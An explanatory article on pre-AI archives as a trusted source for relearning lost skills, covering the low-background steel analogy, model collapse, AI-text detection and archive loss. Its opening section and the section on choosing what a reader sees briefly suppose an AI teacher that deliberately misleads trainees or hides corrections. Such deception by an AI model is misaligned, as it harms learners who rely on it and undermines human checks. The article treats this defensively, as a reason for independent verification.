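# Pre-AI archives as a trusted source for relearning lost expertise

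## What is a pre-AI archive, and why is it compared to low-background steel?

A pre-AI archive is a preserved collection of human-written material from before AI-generated text became common. It might hold textbooks, repair manuals, program code or tables of measurements. The archive accepts only material from before a cut-off date, which most people who use the idea put at November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought machine-written prose to the general public. Contamination is the presence of AI-written or AI-altered items in a collection meant to be human-written, whether or not those items are accurate.

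Such an archive could serve as insurance against the loss of a skill. Suppose hospitals let AI systems read X-rays for thirty years. The radiologists who trained without AI retire, their successors learn to supervise software, and eventually hardly anyone can find a tumour on a chest film unaided. Then the hospitals decide that they want human readers again. The AI is the obvious teacher because it reads films better than anyone alive, but people may have reasons to doubt it. It may be wrong about some things, with nobody left who would notice. Or it may deliberately mislead its pupils, because its training gave it aims that its developers never intended or because somebody tampered with it. A distrusted AI teacher is an AI system that people must learn from even though they can't rule out either error or deliberate deception.

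An archive could help these people in two ways. They could use it to check what the AI teaches. For example, a trainee who reads in an AI-written lesson that a certain shadow is harmless could look the shadow up in a 2015 atlas of chest radiology. They could also bypass the AI and learn from the archive instead, in which case the trainee would work through the atlas and its accompanying textbooks without opening the lesson. Checking demands less of the archive, because the AI still supplies the order of topics, the explanations and the exercises, and the archive only has to cover the claims that matter. For bypassing, the archive has to supply all of this. Both uses rely on the fact that a 2015 atlas cannot repeat the errors of an AI system that did not yet exist.

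Since the week after ChatGPT came out, people have compared pre-AI material to low-background steel, made before the first nuclear explosions. Most of them wanted old text for purposes other than relearning a lost skill, so the comparison may not fully apply to that use.

### Steel from before the bomb

Steel is iron with a little carbon in it, and neither is naturally radioactive. From 1856 until the middle of the twentieth century, steelmakers relied on the Bessemer converter, a vessel in which they blew air through molten pig iron to burn off the excess carbon. After 1945 that air carried fallout from nuclear explosions, including cobalt-60, a radioactive form of cobalt. *60Co Contamination in Iron and Steel* (2013), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, explains that cobalt stays in the metal because it melts and bonds much as iron does, whereas caesium-137 leaves with the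 dust and radium-226 with the slag.

This makes no difference in a bridge, but it matters in an instrument built to count very faint radiation, because the instrument also counts radiation from its own walls. Physicists call that unwanted count the background, hence the name "low-background steel". Pant (2025), in *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset*, gives an example from a 2007 paper by Timothy Lynch. Steel from the hull of the battleship USS Indiana went into a shielded room in Richland, Washington, where staff measure radioactivity inside people's bodies.

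Besides fallout, the Department of Homeland Security analysts list three ways for cobalt-60 to get into steel. After the 1950s, operators of blast furnaces set pellets of cobalt-60 into the brick lining to track its wear with a radiation detector outside. As the bricks burned away, the pellets dropped into the melt. Lost medical and industrial radiation sources also went into furnaces with scrap metal, and neutrons can turn the ordinary cobalt in some steels into the radioactive kind. By 2013 the analysts attributed most of the contamination to scrap and no longer counted fallout as a significant source. Steel made before 1945 predates both the pellets and the fallout, so its age rules out contamination from either.

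The popular story that fallout got into all metal smelted after 1945, which the columnist Shelly Palmer repeated in June 2025, may be overstated. In the 1960s the US National Bureau of Standards looked for this contamination in metal from about thirty plants in North America and one in Argentina, where fallout had been five to ten times lighter. Rodriguez-Pasqués, Steinberg and colleagues reported the results in 1972 in *Low-Level Radioactivity Measurements on Aluminum, Steel and Copper*. Railway rails made good samples because the makers stamp the year on them. The yearly averages showed no dramatic jump during the fallout period, and the few Argentine samples were similar to the rest. The researchers concluded that the radioactivity was probably natural and came from the ores or other raw materials. Most of the alpha-particle readings on steel were within one standard error of zero, so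 the instruments could have missed traces that would still affect a more sensitive detector. Even so, the results suggest that a date of manufacture alone doesn't prove that a piece of metal is contaminated.

The need for old steel has mostly passed, and ordinary new steel now works for all but the most sensitive instruments. From the 1950s, steelmakers replaced the Bessemer converter with a process that uses pure oxygen instead of air. In 1963 the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty ended most atmospheric testing. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.3 years, so less than one part in 3,000 of what was in the air or the metal in 1963 remains in 2026. UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2008) shows that at the peak in 1963, fallout from the tests added an average of 0.11 millisieverts a year to the roughly 2.4 that people receive from natural sources. By 2008 it added 0.005.

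### What people wanted the old text for

Kyle McDonald, a programmer and artist, made the comparison on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. According to Pant's account of the post, McDonald likened data collected before 2022, for use by future AI systems, to the steel used in sensitive detectors.

*The Low-Background Steel of AI* (Rickard, 2023) also discusses training AI. Language models learn from internet text, and they were writing more and more of it. Even the workers on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon marketplace where companies pay people to label data, had begun using AI to do the work. Rickard did not assume this was bad. Automatic spell-checkers had altered human writing for years without obvious harm to the models trained on it, and a purely human source such as the forum Reddit is full of mistakes and bias that a developer might want to exclude.

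In March 2023, John Graham-Cumming, a programmer who later joined the board of the internet company Cloudflare, set up a website to list sources of content from before AI generation became widespread. He announced it in June 2025 on the forum Hacker News, under the name jgrahamc, in a post titled *Low-background Steel* (2025). The rest of the title describes the content as free of AI contamination but gives no use for it. Readers suggested their own uses, and one of the first to comment suspected that the point was to avoid training AI on its own output.

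*Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, makes the fullest argument for that purpose. Model collapse is the tendency of AI systems to deteriorate when developers train them repeatedly on AI output. In the paper's example, 1 percent of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue, so a random sample of 20 people has about an 82 percent chance of containing no red hats (0.99^20). A model trained on a sample without red hats produces only blue ones. Once its output is mixed with the original data, the share of red hats may fall to 0.5 percent, which raises the chance that the next sample contains none to about 90 percent. After enough rounds the red hats disappear, possibly without anyone noticing the change at any one step.

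Pant describes two experiments with different results on how serious this is in practice. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on text from its predecessors, and it got worse even when they kept a tenth of the original data in the training set. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the original data and added each round's output to it, and they did not see the same steady decline. Both results are reasons to keep the original data, but neither requires developers to train on old text alone.

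Burden and colleagues are mainly worried about competition. Companies that gathered their data before 2022 have a nearly clean supply that newcomers can no longer collect, so the group proposes requiring those companies by law to share it. A trusted body, perhaps an international organisation, could hold the data, and a global fund could collect royalties whenever a developer trains on it. One of their models is the treaty under which countries share the genetic material of crop plants. Pant considers the commercial interest of publishers, who might sell their back files to historians, linguists, working reporters and AI developers.

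Using an archive to relearn a skill from a distrusted AI teacher therefore extends these proposals. Burden and colleagues come closest to this use in an aside, where they note that when people cannot tell real content from synthetic, checking information costs more, and those with money and better tools can check more than others. They think access to uncontaminated data would not solve this problem by itself but may well be necessary to solve it.

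A good collection for relearning expertise also differs from a good collection for training a model. A company that trains a model wants bulk and variety, and a few false sentences among billions do little harm. The trainee radiologist needs almost none of that text, but one false sentence about one kind of shadow could lead to a patient's death. Part of the argument for training on pre-AI text still applies to human learners. Model collapse removes rare cases first, and people often call an expert because a case is rare. If AI-written lessons lose rare cases in the same way, an old atlas with a page on an uncommon tumour would show readers what was missing.

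### How far the comparison holds

Fallout decays on its own, but AI-written text stays until somebody deletes it, and more keeps arriving. Chavda (2026) reports in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published by the Pew Research Center, that one in ten of 10,000 randomly chosen webpages collected in July 2026 showed signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing. The 1945 boundary for steel mattered less with each decade after the test ban, but the 2022 boundary for text will probably matter more over time. Recycled steel is a closer parallel than fallout, because melting scrap carries radioactive cobalt from one batch to the next, much as writers repeat what they read on a contaminated page. But about half the cobalt decays every five years, while an error that people keep copying can last indefinitely.

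The comparison is harder to judge on measurement, because detection of AI text has improved. A technician can measure a steel plate's radioactivity with a counter, but for a long time there was no such instrument for text. Rickard called AI output relatively undetectable in 2023, and Burden and colleagues also thought poorly of detection. Both judgements now look dated. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on a large body of human and AI text. The best, a commercial product called Pangram, made almost no mistakes in either direction and held up against tools that disguise AI prose. The other three were less dependable. *SlopShape* (2026), a study of commercial webpages, adds that detectors catch unedited AI text almost perfectly, but that those relying on word choice become unreliable once someone rewords the text. The study's own method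 relies on a page's structure and still worked after rewording. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that the leading AI models can now tell from a single sample whether a human or an AI wrote it.

Authorship can now be measured for much ordinary text, which makes the analogy stronger on this point than it was in 2023, but detection is still not reliable enough for a cautious archivist. When Jabarian and Imas limited false alarms to 0.5 percent, only Pangram met the limit while still catching AI text. At that rate, an archivist who screened a million human-written documents would wrongly discard up to 5,000. The newest detectors are also AI systems, so people who distrust AI would have to rely on the kind of machine they set out to check. For them, proof of a document's date is more useful than a detector's judgment of its style. That proof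 takes more than a file's date stamp, which, as Burden and colleagues warn, anyone can easily change.

Pre-AI text is clearly easier to supply than low-background steel, because a thousand libraries can each hold a full copy of the same textbook file, whereas a battleship can be salvaged only once. When pre-AI material is scarce, it is usually because somebody owns it. Burden and colleagues point to email, messaging and photo-storage companies, which hold vast amounts of pre-2022 data outside the public domain. Someone relearning a trade would have little use for old emails, but ownership also restricts access to more useful material, such as a turbine maker's internal service manuals.

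Unlike steel, an archive can also go out of date. A hull plate from 1940 shields a detector as well today as it did when salvagers cut it out, but a drug handbook from 2015 may list doses that doctors have since changed.

For relearning, the most serious weakness of the analogy is that steel used as a shield only has to be clean, while a lesson must also be true and complete enough to learn from. Pant illustrates the first problem with an invented case in which a local paper reports in April 2019 that 300 people attended a council hearing, and an editor corrects the figure to 30 the next day. Both items are human-written and predate ChatGPT by more than three years, yet anyone who finds only the first will be wrong by a factor of ten. Old textbooks contain similar mistakes, which no test for AI authorship will find. Even a shelf of entirely correct radiology books could be incomplete, leaving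 out a step that every trainee of the time learned by working beside a colleague.

People can still make low-background steel and write without AI. Physicists can order the steel new, and Pant cites a 2016 paper on the PandaX-II experiment, which used it for a detector's pressure vessel. For some of the most demanding searches, physicists have used copper instead. *A Preliminary Investigation into the Electrodeposition and Synthesis of Radiopure Copper-Chromium Alloys* (2025) describes detectors built from newly made, extremely pure copper, and tests an alloy because the pure metal is soft. For writing, the Authors Guild, an American writers' association, began certifying books as human-authored in January 2025. The certification is based on a signed agreement with the author, who may still use AI to check spelling or to brainstorm.

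For a skill that is dying out, however, this remedy works only while there are practitioners left to write new teaching material. A foundry can make clean steel at any time because metallurgists still know how. But once the last radiologist who could read a film unaided is gone, anyone writing a radiology textbook will have to take its contents from old books or from the AI.

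## What has been kept, and could people use it without an AI?

Most large collections of pre-AI material belong to organisations that set out to preserve a record, and few contain much that was chosen for learners. The table lists the main ones, some of which also appear in Graham-Cumming's catalogue. Several are still growing, so a reader who wants only pre-AI material has to filter them by each item's date.

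| Collection | Date | Size | Medium and holder | Made to teach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia dump | August 2022 | About 6.5 million articles | Download; Wikimedia Foundation, with copies elsewhere | No, a reference work |
| Project Gutenberg | Since 1971; mostly books from before 1931 | Over 75,000 books | Download; a volunteer non-profit | No, though it includes old textbooks |
| Wayback Machine | Since 1996 | Over a trillion web pages | Servers; Internet Archive | No |
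| Printed books | Any | Tens of millions of volumes in the largest libraries | Paper; national and university libraries | Textbooks, yes |
| Arctic Code Vault | 2 February 2020 | 21 terabytes of code | 186 reels of film; GitHub | No |
| Software Heritage | Since 2016 | Over 20 billion source files | Servers; a non-profit begun at the French institute Inria | No |
| Tech Tree | 2022 | Selected technical works, plus Wikipedia in five languages | Same Arctic vault; GitHub | Partly |
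| Manual for Civilization | Since about 2014 | About 3,500 books planned | Paper; Long Now Foundation, San Francisco | Partly |
| ChestX-ray14 | 1992–2015 | 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients | Download; US National Institutes of Health | No |
| SWaT | December 2015 to January 2016 | 11 days of readings from a small water plant | On request; Singapore University of Technology and Design | No |

The Arctic Code Vault has an unusually clear date because GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, copied the active public projects on its site on a single day. According to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*, a project was included if it had changed since the announcement the previous November, had at least 250 stars (users' bookmarks), or had at least one star and a change within the past year. GitHub took only the current version of each project, without its history, and left out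 binary files above 100 kilobytes unless the project had at least 250 stars. The Norwegian firm Piql wrote most of the data to film as compressed QR codes. The reels are now stored in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, 250 metres deep in the permafrost, and each includes a guide in ordinary writing on how to recover the data.

GitHub added the Tech Tree for people who might inherit the reels without knowing what software is. GitHub's *If you don't make it beautiful, it's for sure doomed* describes it as a selection of works, mostly readable by eye, on software, computers and the technologies beneath them. It also contains a full copy of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. According to Changelog's *GitHub Arctic Code Vault's guide to the Tech Tree*, its model was the Manual for Civilization, a library of books that people might want if they had to rebuild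 a society. The archive does include some AI output, in the art etched into the steel vault around the reels.

These two come closest to an archive for relearning, but neither is a course. Arctic World Archive's *The GitHub Tech Tree* quotes the plan for the first version, which was to use almost entirely existing works, none written for an unknown audience. Each book therefore relies on what its original readers already knew. The two datasets have a similar gap. ChestX-ray14 gives a trainee radiologist a film and a label such as "nodule", which software extracted from the original radiologist's report. It does not include the report, so the trainee can't see how the radiologist reached the finding.

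### What a trainee at a water plant would find

A hypothetical town draws its drinking water from a river. For twenty years an AI has set the chemical doses, detected failing pumps and written the work orders. The town now wants someone who could run and repair the plant without the AI, and gives a trainee full access to every collection in the table.

She would find the general science quickly. Wikipedia explains how aluminium sulphate makes fine dirt clump together and settle, and why plants then add chlorine. US federal publications are free of copyright inside the United States, so she could download the Environmental Protection Agency's handbooks on plant performance. A good library might also have *Water Treatment Plant Operation*, a two-volume self-study course from California State University, Sacramento, which has questions and tests throughout and predates ChatGPT by decades.

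The Sacramento course, however, is under copyright, like most modern textbooks, so she probably depends on some library having bought the paper volumes. Scans are a weak substitute. The Internet Archive used to lend scanned copies of printed books, but publishers sued, a US appeals court ruled for them in September 2024, and the Archive withdrew more than 500,000 titles from lending. If she uses only books whose US copyright has expired, the newest date from 1930. A waterworks manual from that year covers chlorination, which American cities had practised since 1908, but not its harmful by-products, which chemists first reported in 1974.

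Copyrighted works at least exist on paper somewhere, but the service manual for the plant's dosing pump may never have been on sale. Some makers post their manuals online, while others give them only to customers and licensed repairers, and a maker that goes out of business may leave no public copy. The program that runs the valves is unlikely to be in GitHub's Arctic archive, because GitHub copied only public projects and a town's control software is normally kept on the town's own machines.

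The plant's internal procedures are the least likely to have reached any archive. They cover details such as which intake to close when the river floods and how long the number two filter actually takes to wash. Utilities have little reason to publish such documents and some reason to withhold them. A 2002 US law required larger water systems to assess their vulnerability to attack and exempted the assessments from public-records requests. The only likely source for the procedures is the plant's own files, and if those have been discarded, no national archive can replace them.

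She would also be short of practice. The questions in the Sacramento course test whether she has understood a chapter, but they don't give her practice with a failing plant. The SWaT data could provide some. Researchers in Singapore ran a small working treatment plant normally for seven days and under simulated cyberattacks for four, recording 51 sensors and actuators. A trainee could hide the labels and try to spot when something goes wrong. But the researchers collected the data to test attack-detection software, so somebody would have to turn it into exercises first.

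### What has already disappeared

Much of what a plant's neighbours, suppliers and regulators once put online is gone. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* tested just under a million pages that were online at some point between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, a quarter no longer worked, including 38 percent of those from 2013 and about one in five of those from 2021. In most cases somebody had removed the page but the site still existed.

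The Pew data most relevant to a water plant come from its check of links on about 500,000 government pages. About 21 percent of the pages had at least one dead link, and the rates were highest on pages belonging to city governments, which run many American waterworks. The loss is smaller than this suggests, since only 6 percent of the individual links failed and some of the documents had probably just moved. But Pew counted a page as lost only when the server returned one of nine definite error codes, so a page whose owner had replaced the text counted as alive.

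These figures also describe the live web, and copies may exist elsewhere. Pew drew its million pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies large parts of the web for researchers, so a copy of each had existed there at least once. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looked up Pew's wider set of 5.4 million addresses in the Wayback Machine. Of all the addresses, 26 percent were dead, but the Wayback Machine had a copy for 16 percent, which leaves one in ten with no copy there. (The summary at the top of the article puts the rescue rate at about 15 percent of dead pages. By its own table the rate is about three-fifths.)

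Older pages fared worse. The Wayback Machine had saved only about 38 percent of the dead general pages from 2013, so nearly a quarter of that year's pages were missing from both the live web and the archive. The near-complete rescue of pages from the last three years is somewhat misleading, because the Internet Archive had recently loaded Common Crawl's own files. Its staff also did not check whether the saved copies showed the right content. Neither study could count manuals behind customer logins, which crawlers never reached.

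The same analysis found that 18 percent of the addresses were still live but missing from the Wayback Machine. These pages are the most exposed now that site owners have begun to block the Internet Archive. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that Reddit announced a block in 2025 to stop AI companies from using the Archive to get for free the discussions Reddit was selling them. EFF, an American digital-rights group, reported in March 2026 that the New York Times had begun using technical barriers that go beyond the usual request that crawlers stay away. By then the practice was common. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* counts 241 news sites in nine countries that disallow at least one of the Archive's four crawlers, and Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* counts 340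 local outlets alone by June 2026.

Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Internet Archive instead of paying for them. The Archive calls this fear unfounded and cites Andrew Deck, one of the journalists who first reported the story, who found that none of the publishers could point to direct evidence that this had happened. His finding doesn't prove that it never happened, and The Next Web considers the publishers' complaint about AI training justified.

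For a pre-AI archive, the damage so far is probably modest. A crawler blocked in 2026 mostly misses pages written in 2026, which would fall after the cut-off date anyway, though it also can't go back for older pages it missed. News is also of little use to the water trainee, who would be hurt more by losing Reddit, where people in many trades swap advice on problems the manual leaves out. The bigger danger is that an owner will ask the Archive to hide captures it already has, because readers could then lose access to a page that is still stored on a server.

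### A trustee for old data

Besides the sharing rules and royalties already described, Burden and colleagues propose a "data trustee" that would store the surviving pre-2022 data and collect as much as possible now, before more of it disappears. They would also include some later material, because they think data from 2024 may be clean enough for training AI and that better tools may eventually remove that year's relatively crude AI text. Under the sharing rules, anyone with a demonstrable need could use the data for a fee based on reasonable costs, and the trustee would have access points in different regions. Non-commercial uses that people agree are beneficial might be free.

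A town relearning how to run its waterworks would seem to qualify for free access, but the proposal is for AI developers, and some of it doesn't suit human learners. For sensitive data, the group suggests federated learning, in which a developer trains a model on data that never leaves its owner. This doesn't help a trainee, who has to read the documents themselves. The looser cut-off is also harder to accept for learners, because a single false sentence can harm them.

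Existing law does little to help newcomers get access to old data. The group looks mainly at the European Union, where the most promising route is a claim that a dominant company is abusing its position. The claimant has to show that the company dominates a market, is blocking access to the data, and has no good reason to refuse. Usually the refusal must also shut competitors out of a second market that depends on the data. Such cases take years, and the data holder can invoke copyright, trade secrets or privacy in its defence. Even a claimant who wins may not know what kind of access to expect, since a court could order a full copy, a limited online connection or only federated learning. Germany added a provision specifically for data access in 2021, but it has yet to prove effective. The EU's AI Act sets data quality rules for developers of AI systems but puts no direct duty on data holders.

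The trainee's case would be weaker still, because she is not competing with the pump maker, and the pump maker may not dominate any market. A rule written for her purpose would be more like the duty publishers have in many countries to give a national library a copy of each book, extended to service manuals. The main objection would be trade secrecy, and keeping deposited manuals closed to readers for some years might partly address it.

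Burden and colleagues also warn that a central trustee could leak private data, that an attacker could contaminate its store, and that it would need money and political independence for decades. Private data may have to be stored centrally anyway, but textbooks and manuals contain little of it, so many libraries could hold full copies and compare them. GitHub did something similar for code. It arranged backups with the Internet Archive and Software Heritage, and gave reels of the most popular projects to three libraries on three continents.

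### Who chooses what the reader sees

If a trustee did collect everything, the trainee would have far more than she could read. Someone or something would have to find the right page, turn its scan into text, perhaps translate it and probably shorten it. AI systems do all of these well. But an AI that does them also controls what she sees, and it can mislead her without altering the archive, for example by showing her the 1998 bulletin and leaving out the 2004 correction.

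*INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how this works in practice. It describes a research tool of the same name, built on Anthropic's Claude, that searches internal company documents made public through lawsuits, mostly from the tobacco, fossil-fuel and chemical industries. The largest collection has some 150 million pages, or about 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads. The tool handles at most 500,000 tokens at a time, roughly five scholarly books, because models become less reliable as they process more text at once. One session can therefore cover about 1/800,000 of that collection.

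A search for the "College of Tobacco Knowledge", a series of courses at which the industry trained its spokesmen, returned 2,936 documents. Removing duplicates left 1,063. Akselrad and Proctor then dropped the largest files and everything written after the college closed, leaving 430. A person made these cuts and could say what they were, which Akselrad and Proctor present as an advantage over tools in which software decides what is relevant. But INDRA also has a more convenient mode in which a user types a question in plain language and an AI agent, rather than the user, finds and ranks the documents before several other agents read them.

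The tool has good defences against making things up. It can use only the documents in the session and background knowledge, which it must label, and an ordinary program with no AI compares every quotation with the source text. In the developers' tests, none of INDRA's 3,643 quotations was made up. The same company's Claude Sonnet 5, given the same documents without these safeguards, invented a handful of quotations and credited 5 to 9 percent of real ones to the wrong document, compared with about 0.5 percent for INDRA. A town that distrusts AI could adopt the quotation checker as it is, since anyone with enough programming skill can inspect it.

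Omissions are harder to catch. INDRA has to report which documents contain no evidence for a claim, and it logs the ones it excluded and why, which helps an honest inquiry. But the user sees the reasons only for documents that were selected. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes the same problem in academic work and calls it the "bias of ignorance", because a reader can't notice a paper that never came up. Its own trial search missed an important paper.

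AI search can systematically leave out some kinds of material, even when nobody intends it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that the rankers behind it favour material that is recent, well documented and in a major language. Someone trying to learn from old documents needs nearly the opposite of recent material. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reviews work in which search models favoured formal prose, and other work in which they favoured AI-written passages over human ones. A fitter's blunt note about a sticking valve could therefore rank below a polished brochure, and in a collection that mixes old and new text, an AI-written page might come first. In a study of a colonial photo archive, *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval* (2026) traces bias in image retrieval to incomplete descriptions, rare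 subjects and black-and-white images, all of which are common in old technical files.

Scan quality matters more for a plant manual than for a company memo. INDRA works from text that software has extracted from the scans, and it shows a warning when the extraction looks poor. In the tobacco example, it set aside 18 documents because they had no text. Wiring diagrams and pump curves have hardly any text either, so a similar system could miss the page a repairer needs. Small errors can also be serious. US rules require at least 0.2 milligrams of disinfectant per litre in water entering the pipes from a treated river source, and a scan that loses the decimal point turns that into 2. Translation and summary can introduce similar errors, and a reader who doesn't know the original language can't easily find them.

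Akselrad and Proctor also found that INDRA's answers could rely too heavily on its sources' claims. In one session using Exxon's employee magazines, it described the company as having treated climate change as a debated but serious physical question, when by the 1980s Exxon was campaigning against the scientific consensus. A pump maker's brochure is less deceptive, but it is still advertising. Asking again may not settle the matter, because INDRA's answers vary between runs and depend partly on how earlier questions were worded.

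People used libraries without AI for a long time. A trainee can look up "Water—Purification" in a library catalogue and find the relevant books together on a shelf. Akselrad and Proctor point out that she can reach only what some cataloguer thought to index. The catalogue may also no longer be free of AI. According to *Understanding Generative AI-mediated User Engagement with Academic Library Resources* (2026), AI features are entering library search tools faster than institutions are making rules for them. A library that wants to keep a catalogue without AI will have to save a copy of it.

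Keyword search covers every word in every scanned page, indexed or not, and gives the same answer each time. *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save* (Cohen, 2026) contrasts this with Claude, which returned different articles for identical searches of the academic literature. Two trainees who run the same keyword search can compare results, and if the results change, they know that somebody has changed the collection or the software. INDRA includes a keyword search, which found all 1,547 uses of "climate" in 241 Exxon documents without a language model.

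Keyword search works well only if the searcher knows which words the documents use. INDRA's AI search can connect "phthalate migration" with a memo that mentions only "plasticizer leaching", and a keyword search can't. But a historian who knows that tobacco companies wrote "YAS" for "young adult smoker" can find every instance with a keyword search, whereas an AI might never treat the letters as important. Beginners are at a disadvantage with keyword search because they don't know the terms. A trainee who sees cloudy water and doesn't know the word "turbidity" will type "cloudy" and miss most of the literature.

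A reading list solves that problem, because the first book on it teaches the vocabulary. Somebody still chose the books, but the list is short, open to inspection and the same for everyone. Such lists already exist for water operators. US states license them by exam, and the organisations that write the exams have long recommended books to study. A list from 2015 was also compiled without any influence from current AI.

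Offline copies protect all three methods from later interference. All of English Wikipedia, with pictures, takes up roughly 100 gigabytes, and a free program called Kiwix can search it on a laptop with no internet connection. Nobody can then reorder the results or withdraw a page. The Wayback Machine is too big to copy this way, and reading most of the film in Svalbard requires a scanner and decoding software.

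The trainee could still ask an AI where to look, then run a keyword search on the key terms in its answer to see what it left out. If the search finds forty documents about a valve and the AI's summary draws on three, she knows to open some of the others. For the core of her training, she may need neither the AI nor the search. The books on an exam list and the plant's own binders would fit on a few shelves, and she could read them all.

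## How clean is the old material, and how can its date be proved?

People who call old text "uncontaminated" may mean that a human wrote it, that nobody has altered it since, or that it is true. A date before 2022 makes human authorship likely, but somebody may have edited the text later, and human writers make mistakes.

### Human-written, unaltered and true

Software was publishing readable prose well before ChatGPT. In 2014 the Associated Press began to automate its quarterly stories on company earnings, and by 2015 a program was producing about 3,000 of them a quarter by fitting financial figures into prepared sentences. In July 2015 one of these stories reported that Netflix's share price had fallen 71 percent since the start of the year. Netflix had just split each share into seven, and the program had compared the new price with the old one without adjusting for the split. The adjusted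 price had more than doubled. An archivist who filters only by date would accept this story, although no person wrote it and it was wrong.

The practice is even older on Wikipedia. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of automated writing on the site, traces it to the first Wikipedia bot, which turned US census results into articles. Programs have written more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. Machine translation is another source of automated text, since free translators have been online since the late 1990s and many site owners have published their raw output. If a translation program dropped "not" from a pump manual in 2012, the English page would be ten years older than ChatGPT and would still give repairers the wrong instruction.

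Older machine text can still help someone check a distrusted AI, because it predates that AI's errors.

Later alteration is harder to rule out, because the date on a webpage usually records when it first appeared, and its owner can rewrite the text without changing the date. Comparing two tests suggests that this happens. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, ran three commercial detectors on 15,700 articles dated between January 2020 and November 2022 that Common Crawl had fetched in March 2026. The detectors flagged 1.4 to 1.8 percent of them, and Graphite counted every flag as a false alarm. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran one of the same detectors, Pangram, on 20,100 pages that Common Crawl had fetched before 2022. It flagged two pages, or 0.01 percent.

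Pangram flagged pages with an old date about 180 times as often as pages with an old capture, though the comparison is rough because the tests used different kinds of page and possibly different versions of Pangram. Some of Graphite's false alarms may be old articles that somebody rewrote with AI. An archivist should therefore go by the date of capture wherever there is one. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) took a similar precaution in *SnapJudge*. They needed scientific writing that was certainly human, so they used only papers submitted between 2019 and 2021 and never revised afterwards.

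A text can pass both tests and still be false. In 1923 the zoologist Theophilus Painter counted 48 chromosomes in human cells, and biology textbooks repeated the number for three decades, until Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan counted 46 in 1955. The old number was wrong from the start, unlike advice that was right when written but is now out of date. A student who compared a dozen textbooks from 1950 would not have found the error, because they all agreed.

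AI-written text can be true, but it seems to carry extra risk. Wiki Education, a non-profit that has university students edit Wikipedia, uses the AI detector Pangram to find contributions that need a closer look. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the sources cited in flagged text often don't contain the claims they are cited for.

### How much AI text has appeared since 2022

The cut-off date matters more now that AI text is common. Visokay and colleagues made the most careful count so far, using 5.1 million web pages from Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that by the last snapshot, about 24 percent of pages with a reasonable amount of text contained AI-written or AI-edited prose. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

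They scored every page with a free version of Pangram, and the English ones also with a detector that measures how predictable the wording is to a language model. Both make many mistakes. On pages from before 2022, where nearly every flag had to be an error, the free Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. These errors often seemed to come from the site's template rather than its text. In tests, it caught about 72 percent of fully AI-written English and only 36 percent of AI text in other languages. Visokay and colleagues estimated these error rates for each kind of page and corrected the totals. Even so, their corrected figures imply that about 2 percent of pages had AI text in December 2021, when hardly any did, which gives a rough size for the remaining error.

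The Pew Research Center estimated that one in ten webpages showed signs of AI writing. It used the same free detector a month earlier, on English pages only and without this correction. Visokay and colleagues put the share for English pages at 33 percent, and the AI text that the detector missed explains only part of the gap. If the detector catches 72 percent of AI text, wrongly flags about 1 percent of human pages and flags 10 percent of pages overall, the true share would be about 13 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from different thresholds and from Visokay and colleagues' decision to leave out pages with little text. Both counts show the share rising quickly. More than a third of the pages that Pew could date to after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI, although only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date that software can read.

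AI text is unevenly spread, which helps anyone gathering technical material now. Visokay and colleagues found it on about 6 percent of .gov and .edu pages and on 29.5 percent of .com pages. Nearly four-fifths of the growth came from sites that few others link to, mostly those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. A recent government handbook is therefore less likely to contain AI text than a recent page by a roofing contractor, but tradespeople like the contractor have always provided some of the most practical advice in their trades.

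For Wikipedia, the recent figures cover only Wiki Education's students. An earlier post from the organisation, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, reports that Pangram flagged 178 of the 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022, and none from before ChatGPT's launch. The flagged share of student-added text peaked in spring 2025 and fell to just above 10 percent after staff began to intervene. Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses. The latest broader sample comes from a 2024 paper, *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, which set two detectors to wrongly flag 1 percent of older articles and found that they flagged over 5 percent of newly created English ones. The English edition banned chatbot text in March 2026, though it still allows AI-assisted translation and light copyediting. Readers can avoid most AI text by using the August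 2022 copy, or by opening an article's history and choosing a version from before the cut-off date.

In research, AI text is most common in review papers, which summarise a field and are what a beginner would read first. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, checked the titles and abstracts of computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 43.3 percent of reviews and 23.3 percent of other papers from 2025, up from 7.4 and 2.7 percent in 2023. It raised no false alarms on papers from 2020 to 2022. A second method, which estimates the AI share of a whole batch of papers from the adjectives in them, wrongly attributed 13.1 percent of reviews from those earlier years to AI. Corrected for this error, its estimates for 2025 were 28.2 percent for reviews and 18.9 percent for other papers. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted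 text in scholarly writing* (2025) puts the share at around 10 percent for papers in all fields published in 2024.

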